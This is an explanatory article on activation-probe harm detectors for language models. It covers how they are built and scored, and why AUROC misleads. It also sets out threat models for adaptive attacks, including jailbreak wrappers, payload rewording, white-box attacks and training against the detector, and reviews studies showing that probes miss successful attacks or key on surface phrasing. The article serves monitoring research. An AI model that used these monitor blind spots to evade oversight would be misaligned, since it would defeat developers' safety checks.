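# Adaptive attacks on harm detectors that read a language model's activations

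## How activation-based harm detectors work and how their robustness is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and generates more of it. Companies that offer LLMs to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Refusal training is unreliable, so developers also run monitors alongside the model. Many of these monitors are themselves language models that judge the text of a request or an answer. An activation-based harm detector instead reads activations, the numbers that the protected model computes while it processes the text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google has deployed such detectors in Gemini.

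These detectors do well on ordinary harmful requests. It is less clear whether they keep working when somebody alters a request to evade them, or when training pushes the model towards activations that its detector scores as harmless. Published results vary widely, partly because researchers measure robustness differently. For example, a detector can do very well on one standard measure and still miss most harmful requests in use, and an attack that evades a detector can still leave the attacker with a useless answer.

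### Tokens, layers and activations

Before an LLM processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. As a result, "shoot" ends up with a different vector in a question about wedding photography than in a threat. The vectors at all layers are the model's activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers at every layer.

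A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, here harmful content or intent. Whoever trains it needs example texts with labels, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless. Each text goes through the LLM once, and the trainer stores the activations from a chosen layer. The simplest common design is linear. It gives the token at position $t$ the score

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

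where $h_t$ is the token's activation vector, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The dot product $w \cdot h_t$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation points in the direction $w$. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ then converts a score into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, and leaves the LLM alone, until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the cross-entropy,

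$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

which grows without limit as the probe becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

$w$ can also be computed without optimisation, by subtracting the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this for twelve small open models with 100 examples of each class. The resulting directions ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost without error, in tests that included prompts from collections not used in the fitting.

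A probe may learn any difference between its harmful and harmless training examples, including differences unrelated to harm. In the raw data for that experiment, every harmful prompt from the collection that supplied the training examples ended in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. A classifier that used only final punctuation could tell them apart nearly perfectly. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything, but some confounds are harder to spot.

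A probe's performance also depends on which layers it reads. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a lot could go wrong, a category broader than harmful requests. They compared layers by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest (cross-validation), and chose layer 31 of 80. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead joined the activations of all layers end to end. Their probe missed more attacks when they gave it fewer layers.

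### From token scores to one verdict

A request of 300 tokens produces 300 scores, and the detector has to deliver one decision. Aggregation is the rule that turns the per-token scores into a single score $S$ for the whole text. The detector flags the text if $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The mean gives all $n$ tokens an equal say:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t .$$

The maximum takes only the highest-scoring token:

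$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_{t}\, s_t .$$

The maximum of rolling means lies in between. It averages the scores inside a window of $T$ consecutive tokens, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average:

$$S_{\text{roll}} = \max_{i}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} s_{i+k} .$$

In an attention-weighted probe, training also determines how much each token should count. Such a probe has two learned vectors, $v$ for scoring a token and $q$ for weighting it:

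$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q \cdot h_j)} .$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs of vectors and add the results.

The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a detector flags a request. Suppose a request of 100 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score 4 and ninety harmless ones that score −2, and the threshold is 0. The mean is −1.4, so the request passes. The maximum is 4, so the detector flags it. The maximum of rolling means is also 4 with a window of ten tokens, but it drops to −0.5 with a window of forty, the size that McKenzie and colleagues used, because the window then includes thirty harmless tokens as well as the ten harmful ones. If a harmless request has one token that scores 4 and 99 that score −2,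 the maximum raises a false alarm, but the ten-token rolling mean does not, because it never exceeds −1.4.

Attention weighting can in principle get both cases right, since training can teach the probe which tokens to weight. But the probe can also weight the wrong tokens. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" received a high score, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Across all their test datasets, the attention-weighted rule and the mean did well, as did a variant that weights each token by its own score. Using only the last token's score consistently did badly.

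The training labels describe whole exchanges, which creates a further difficulty for detectors that follow an answer while the model is still generating it. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph even though only one goes on to give harmful detail. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over sixteen tokens and concentrate the training penalty on the positions where the average is highest, so a harmless opening has very little effect on training. In use, they replace the sixteen-token average with an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a single stored number.

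Developers put up with these complications because probes add little computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier of only four billion parameters uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe on a single layer uses around a million times less computation than LLM monitors of similar accuracy. These comparisons leave out training, and they assume that whoever does the monitoring also runs the model, since nobody else has the activations. Both assumptions are reasonable for a company that serves its own model. Because probes use so little computation, they are also a natural first stage in a cascade, where one detector passes uncertain cases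 to another that needs more computation.

### Changing the request, and knowing the detector

The payload is the harmful request itself, without any text around it. As a harmless example, suppose developers trained a model to refuse questions about baking, and the payload is "How do I bake sourdough bread?" A jailbreak wrapper keeps the question unchanged and adds text around it meant to make the model comply, such as a story in which the model plays a baker training an apprentice. A payload transformation changes the question itself but keeps its purpose. The user might ask what turns flour, water and a live starter into a crusty loaf, put the question in code, or ask separately about flour, fermentation and oven heat.

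Wrappers and payload transformations challenge a probe in different ways. A wrapper leaves the payload's words in place for the probe to score, though their activations can shift because they depend on the preceding text. A payload transformation produces new tokens, and training on wrapped requests, however many, may teach the probe little about them. Papers do not always separate the two kinds of attack. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups role-play stories and encoding schemes as "template-based" attacks, so a result under that label may concern wrappers, transformed payloads or a mixture.

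How well a detector withstands attack depends on what the attacker knows about it and can do to it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For harm detectors, we can distinguish four levels of access. An attacker with no access to the detector sees only how the model responds. An attacker who sees the detector's scores, or only its decisions to flag or pass, can try many versions of a request and keep those that pass. An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe can calculate how any change to the input would change the score. An attacker who controls training can alter the activations that the model produces. A developer who uses a detector's verdicts as a training signal can also do this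 unintentionally.

In security research, white-box access means full knowledge of a system, and black-box access means only the ability to query it. Aremu and colleagues add a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker knows how the detector works but cannot query the deployed copy. Such an attacker can still build a substitute and test attacks on it. If the detector is public and always gives the same verdict on the same input, the substitute is an exact replica, and any input that evades it will also evade the deployed copy.

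An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector when constructing the attack. Aremu and colleagues give a narrower, formal definition, under which an attack is adaptive to a family of detectors if the attacker queries some member of the family and uses the returned score or decision to produce or select the attack. An attacker who repeatedly rewords a request in response to the model's refusals, but ignores the detector, is not adaptive under either definition. Someone who reads a paper about a probe and works out a likely blind spot, but never runs the probe, is adaptive only under the broader definition.

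Carlini and colleagues consider evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were designed for existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that an informed attacker would quickly fix. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the design. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow only a small secret, such as a key, which the defender must be able to replace easily and the attacker must not be able to extract by querying the system. A defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true.

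When a company keeps its model's weights on its own servers, most of its users cannot calculate anything from them. A white-box test then measures the worst case, and the rate at which real users evade the detector may be far lower. Carlini and colleagues say that a study of spammers who cannot see the filter should look very different from a study of worst-case behaviour. Researchers who report an evasion rate therefore need to report the attacker's level of access with it.

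### Recall, false alarms and the trouble with AUROC

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. All three depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful inputs but also more harmless ones. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate at 1% and report the resulting recall.

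Many papers report the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It is also the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, or the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. But a detector is usable only at false-positive rates below about 1%, and that range makes up one hundredth of the average. A detector that caught no harmful inputs at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

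Real detectors can have a high AUROC but low recall at a low false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.30 at 1% false positives. On the same prompts, the AUROC of another classifier, WildGuard, was only about 0.06 higher, at 0.998, but its recall was more than three times as high, at 0.996. Both classifiers read text rather than activations, but AUROC and recall are calculated the same way for probes. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, but the best of them caught just 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives. The best LLM monitor in their comparison caught 55%.

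Recall at 1% false positives can mean rather different things in different papers, because it depends on the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold depended on only seven or eight of them. A third of the 750 were designed to look dangerous, and ShieldGemma did worst on those. Its recall would probably have been higher if the threshold had been set on everyday traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds on 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations, which makes the figure more stable but the test easier.

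Nor is 1% a strict limit once harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 80% recall raises 80 true alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1% it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is then genuine, and a human reviewer would work through about 125 false alarms for each true one. In general, if a share $\pi$ of all requests is harmful, the share of alarms that are genuine, called precision, is

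$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}} .$$

In this example, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless requests to bring false alarms down to one per true alarm without losing recall.

Test sets tend to conceal how imprecise detectors are when attacks are rare, because the sets contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of a related kind of detector, which inspects the recorded actions of AI agents for signs that planted instructions have taken control. In the test sets that included both harmless and harmful samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. They then tested their own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When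 attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved that precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

These numbers are why developers set thresholds so cautiously. When Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold for their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. They treated false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions, which are hard to tell from attacks, as more tolerable and gave them less weight than missed attacks. A cautious threshold also makes evasion easier, because a transformed request only has to score below a threshold that is already high. The first-stage probe in a cascade can use a lower threshold, since its false alarms trigger some extra computation and do not immediately block a user.

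### When an evasion counts

An attacker must both get past the detector and get a harmful answer from the model. Disguising a request can prevent a harmful answer, either because the model no longer understands what the user wants or because the rewording has made the request harmless.

Suppose researchers transform 200 harmful requests and send each to the model. The detector fails to flag 100 of them. The model gives harmful answers to only 120 of the 200, and the detector fails to flag 30 of those 120.

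| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Detector passes | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

A naive evasion rate counts everything that passes, 100 out of 200, or 50%. If only the 120 requests that still produce harm count as harmful inputs, the miss rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The attacker's success rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The last two are connected:

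$$\text{attacker's success rate} = \text{share of requests that draw a harmful answer} \times \text{miss rate},$$

here $0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. Neither can stand in for the other. Imagine a clumsier transformation after which only 8 of 200 requests draw a harmful answer, and the detector misses all 8. The miss rate is 100%, which is bad news about the detector, while the attacker succeeds 4% of the time. A better model might make much more of the same disguised requests, and the detector would then offer no protection against them.

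Disguising a request and its answer lowers the quality of the model's answers, by an amount that varies a great deal with the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues applied two known attacks that break up a request and obscure the answer to a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one of them and 32.3% under the other. The researchers infer that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less, which seems fair given the gap between these two.

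Careful studies therefore check whether the model's answers are harmful. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attack requests as stories, then used an automated grader to confirm that the replies were still harmful. Aremu and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the answer is harmful and the detector doesn't flag it. They calculate evasion as a share of harmful answers, which corresponds to the 25% in the example above.

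Counting attacks that did not produce a harmful response can make a detector look much worse than it is. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that 43% of the attacks one of its detectors missed had not produced a harmful response. For another of its methods, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 81.5% to 95.9% when only successful attacks were counted.

The error can also go in the other direction. In the table above, the detector is good at catching the requests that draw harmful answers, so only 15% of requests both pass the detector and draw a harmful answer. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 30% would do both. With a detector that tends to miss the requests the model answers, the share would be higher than expected.

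Karne found such clustering when he tested harmful but indirectly worded requests on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. He counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts, and measured recall separately for answered and refused requests. At 1% false positives, two activation probes caught 67% and 71% of the requests that the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered. Much of their apparently good recall therefore came from requests that the model refused anyway. Their AUROC, calculated over all the harmful requests together, was still above 0.9.

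### Detecting harmful intent and predicting which attacks succeed

Harmful intent is a property of a request, but whether the request succeeds also depends on the model that receives it, how that model samples its words, and who judges the result. In an August 2026 audit, *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues asked whether a score that is good at spotting harmful intent also ranks successful attacks above failed ones.

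To measure this cleanly, Luo and colleagues built a method called Active Attention Probing. It uses attention, the mechanism by which an LLM mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. Existing attention-based detectors take their readings at places that depend on the prompt. A jailbreak wrapper therefore changes both the content and where the detector measures it, so it is unclear which change moved the score. Luo and colleagues instead insert three learned vectors at a fixed place in the system region, the part of the prompt before the user's text, and leave the user's text unchanged. They then record how much weight the prompt's final position gives to these vectors in a set of attention heads, the components that do the mixing. A classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless prompts turns these weights into a score. The method resembles the probes described above but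 uses attention weights instead of activation vectors. The model generates all its answers without the inserted vectors, which are used only for scoring.

The test targeted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each in a plain and a wrapped version. Wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. It also made harmful intent harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

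The authors then excluded the harmless prompts and compared the scores of the 27 wrapped attacks that succeeded with those of the 73 that failed. The AUROC was 0.220 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343), where chance would give 0.5. A successful attack outscored a failed one in about a fifth of all pairs, so failed attacks usually scored higher.

A filter built on such a score mostly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of 27 successful ones (14.8%). In the terms of the earlier example, the naive evasion rate is 65%, the miss rate on attacks that work is 85%, and the attacker's success rate is 23%. The naive figure therefore makes the detector look better than it is on successful attacks. The filter still cut harmful answers from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times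 as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false-alarm rate. Knowing who is trying and failing also has some value. But a developer who had seen only the AUROC of 0.803 would have expected the filter to perform much better.

One plausible explanation for the reversal is a selection effect. If the model's refusals depend on something close to what the detector measures, the model refuses the highest-scoring requests, and the successful attacks come from the low-scoring remainder. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features a harm score relies on and separately changes the processes that govern compliance, but they say their design cannot identify the cause. They also found the reversal among unwrapped requests (an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of those requests succeeded), so wrappers do not create it. It also appears in a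 version of the measurement that inserts nothing into the prompt.

The model's internal signals do seem to contain the information needed to predict whether an attack will succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same signals but labelled the examples by outcome, and it ranked successful wrapped attacks above failed ones with an AUROC of 0.930. The AUROC was 0.875 on a family of wrappers not seen in training and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreak prompts. These results are promising but hard to apply, because outcome labels are specific to one model and one judge, so a new model needs new labels. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that classifiers trained this way can do worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

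It is unclear how general the reversal is. The central figure is based on 27 attacks that an automated grader judged successful. A second grader accepted only 14 of them, although the AUROC was the same. With Qwen as the target, the reversal was stronger, but only ten attacks succeeded. With Mistral, the ranking was about as good as chance, but Mistral already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers were often unnecessary. Of 23 combinations of scores, targets, attacks and graders, twelve were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it. However, all 23 draw on the same pool of 200 goals and, by the paper's estimate, amount to only two or three independent tests. The evidence shows that a good score for intent cannot be taken as a good score for stopping successful attacks, but it does not show that the two always move in opposite directions.

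The audit also shows that a threshold set on one dataset can work poorly on another. The harm classifier had an AUROC of 0.985 on prompts like those in its training data and 0.850 on the separate jailbreak collection. But the threshold that Luo and colleagues had set on the original harmless prompts caught just 3% of the harmful prompts in the new collection, while a threshold suited to the new data would have caught 25%. The harmless prompts had changed as well as the harmful ones, and the old threshold no longer suited them. A detector can thus lose most of its recall while its ranking of prompts stays largely intact, even before any attacker has studied it.

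## Whether a probe detects harmful intent or only vocabulary and phrasing

How well a detector detects harmful requests after payload transformations depends on what it learned in training. If a probe responds to alarming words, or to the way harmful test prompts are usually phrased, it may miss a reworded harmful request and flag a harmless question about explosives. A probe that responds to what the user is asking for should avoid both errors. "Intent" here can only mean the purpose that the text expresses, because no probe can tell whether a user who claims to be analysing malware for an employer really has that job.

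Some researchers report near-perfect detection on unfamiliar harmful prompts, while others find that probes miss almost all of them. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the probes' training data. Experiments that control for these differences suggest that probes detect more than vocabulary, but that they often flag harmless requests about dangerous topics.

### The case that probes read intent

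The twelve models Llorente-Saguer tested are three versions each of four small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The base version has only learned to continue text. The instruction-tuned version has also learned to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. In the "abliterated" version, the weights have been edited to remove the refusal mechanism. The harmful training examples came from AdvBench, a list of 520 direct harmful instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions.

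Besides subtracting one average from the other, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction $w$ by maximising a smooth approximation of the AUROC:

$$\hat U(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i - x_j)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of a harmful prompt, $x_j$ is that of a harmless one, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A term is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one and close to 0 when it scores well below, so the average approximates the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. With 100 examples per class, there are 10,000 pairs to learn from.

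Averaged over the twelve models, this direction had an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 0.797 at a 1% false positive rate. The simple difference of averages had a similar AUROC, 0.975, but a recall of only 0.706. A score based on how improbable the text is under the model had a recall below 0.05 on every model, so harmful prompts do not stand out merely because they are unusual.

The direction also transferred to datasets not used to fit it. With Alpaca as the source of harmless prompts, the mean AUROC was 0.961 for harmful prompts from HarmBench and 0.962 for those from JailbreakBench. With XSTest as the source, the figures were slightly higher, at 0.979 and 0.975. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts superficially resemble harmful ones, so a probe that reacted only to alarming words should have done worse on them than on Alpaca.

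Removing the refusal mechanism also made little difference. The probe's AUROC in each abliterated model was within 0.003 of its AUROC in the instruction-tuned counterpart, so the probe cannot have depended on the model's decision to refuse. But this is little evidence that it detects more than vocabulary, because editing a model's weights wouldn't affect a classifier that counted the prompt's words either. The probe's transfer to new collections is stronger evidence that it detects intent, though all of those collections consist of openly worded, single-turn English prompts.

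### The case that probes read words and phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *False Sense of Security* but got very different results. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

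They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval, and tested them on collections the probes had not seen. Each unseen collection was entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so accuracy on AdvBench, which is all harmful, is recall. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained with ForbiddenQuestions, was 99.4% accurate on familiar data and 0.4% accurate on AdvBench. The best of the fourteen probes caught 43.4% of AdvBench.

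Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful from how often its words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless training texts. On familiar collections, these classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test by counting words and short phrases, but this doesn't show that the probes did so.

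In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence's structure and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the sentences without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%, which suggests that they had been reacting to the form of the sentence.

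For the cleaned texts, the researchers had asked for substitutes that looked or sounded like the original words, and one of their examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model may well treat some of these sentences as misspelt versions of the harmful ones. The rephrasing could have removed these traces of the harmful words along with the sentence structure.

The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in every harmful collection tested and at least 99.8% in every harmless one. So the models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least when requests were openly worded, and the errors came from the probes.

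*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more severe failure. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, far below chance. At 0.10, the harmless prompt outscores the harmful one in nine pairs out of ten, so the scores still carry a good deal of information, but in reverse order. Flipping their sign would give an AUROC of 0.90. In practice a developer would not know to do this, and the detector would flag mostly harmless prompts.

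However, removing words can also remove evidence of intent. A request for help with a weapon may no longer be recognisably harmful once the mention of the weapon is removed, and even a perfect detector of intent should then score it lower. The paper's other test avoids this problem by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share the same vocabulary. Standard probes had weaknesses on this test too, but in a small pilot study, training on such pairs helped substantially.

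Probes for other properties also depend on text that reveals the property. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the passages that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the prompt, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### Datasets that give away the label

Developers could reasonably object that nobody would deploy a probe trained on a single pair of collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. They include harmless text, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). The study therefore covers malicious prompts in general, not just harmful requests.

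A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under the usual cross-validation, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin instead held out one entire dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and pooled the results, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Detection also varied widely between held-out datasets. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts.

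A probe could have learned shortcuts because six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label of everything in it. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, and 96.6% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features, which break activations into many components that each ideally correspond to one concept.

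The shortcuts were hard to remove. Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, but it rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The information the probe uses to detect attacks seems to overlap with the information that identifies a prompt's source. None of seven standard remedies came close to closing the gap, and deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

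Still, a fall to 0.912 is much less severe than the collapse Wang and colleagues found. Training on many datasets probably helps, because a quirk that separates the classes in one dataset is less likely to do so in sixteen others.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two main studies differ in more than their results.

| | Llorente-Saguer | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Chosen for each model on validation data | Last layer in the main tests |
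| Tokens read | All, keeping the highest value of each activation entry | Last token only |
| Harmful training prompts | AdvBench | ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval |
| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca |
| Unseen harmful prompts | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | HarmBench and AdvBench |
| Measure on unseen prompts | AUROC, and recall with the threshold set on the test data | Accuracy at the threshold learned in training |

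The choice of layer explains little. Wang and colleagues repeated their test with the first, middle and last layers of three models, and recall on AdvBench never exceeded 46%. Using two other kinds of classifier on the cleaned texts made no real difference either. A probe that reads the last token can work well. When Llorente-Saguer read the last token of prompts in the models' chat format, recall at 1% false positives on the four instruction-tuned models was 0.908, compared with 0.813 for the method in the table. The two ways of reading tokens produce directions almost at right angles to each other, but both can separate these datasets.

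The choice of measure matters more, because recall depends on the probe's threshold and AUROC does not. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above 0, but scores every unseen harmful prompt at −2 and every unseen harmless one at −8. Its recall is zero, although its AUROC is 1. Low accuracy on unseen data could reflect a badly placed threshold, as in Luo and colleagues' audit, where a probe using a threshold from one dataset detected only 3% of harmful prompts in another.

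But the threshold cannot fully explain the low recall on AdvBench. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of Dolly, a harmless collection, and only 1.2% of AdvBench. Raising the threshold until the probe flagged 1% of Dolly could only have reduced its recall on AdvBench further. In four of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of AdvBench. The Gemma figures are arithmetically compatible with an AUROC of up to 0.90, but no threshold would have made the probe useful.

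A more convincing explanation is that the probe learned to recognise questions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so this would separate the two quite well. Such a probe would pass AdvBench's instructions as harmless and flag some of the ordinary questions in Dolly, which is roughly the observed pattern. Llorente-Saguer's training data did not allow this shortcut, since AdvBench and Alpaca are both made up of instructions. A probe could instead have relied on the full stop at the end of every AdvBench prompt, but Llorente-Saguer removed it.

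The same full stop may have contributed to the false alarms on the cleaned AdvBench texts, if the cleaned sentences kept it. But by Llorente-Saguer's count, none of the HarmBench prompts ends in punctuation, and the probes still flagged 63% to 79% of the cleaned HarmBench texts. Other artefacts are easy to miss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Safety Probes* that item numbers in some of their test prompts were correlated with the labels, and that the same requests appeared in both training and test data. They corrected both problems in a follow-up study.

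### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz (2026) tested Llorente-Saguer's approach more directly in *The Entanglement Wall*. He fitted a difference-of-averages probe on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again stripping the final punctuation. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to pairs of requests that had the same topic and a similar form but asked for different things. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

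The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of AdvBench against XSTest, and 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. At the thresholds from the original data, the probes flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

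The same probes, with the same thresholds, flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found false alarm rates of 40% to 80% on those prompts. Activation probes therefore do not inevitably mistake alarming words for harm. But a good result on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe detects intent, because the same probes mostly could not distinguish harmful requests from security analysts' questions about real malware. Such questions are much closer to harmful requests than XSTest's harmless prompts are, since those often use a dangerous word in an innocent sense.

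To test how much the probes depend on vocabulary, Schwarz compared them with two text-only classifiers trained on the same 200 prompts, one counting words and the other short strings of characters. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so surface text alone was enough to nearly match the probes there. But on the matched pairs they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance. The activation probes also scored much lower on these pairs but still clearly beat the text classifiers, which is hard to explain if the probes only counted words.

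Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in their follow-up study. Without retraining, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886 on harm labels from an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a word-based classifier.

A word-counting classifier is a weak baseline, though. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) added stronger text-only baselines, classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. The paper tested 15 models on prompts reworded to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. With 2,000 training examples per class, a linear probe reading the last token of the request had a median AUROC of 0.809. The word-based classifier scored 0.75, and two classifiers using embeddings scored 0.794 and 0.811.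 On these prompts, the large models' activations were overall no better for detecting harm than a small model's embeddings.

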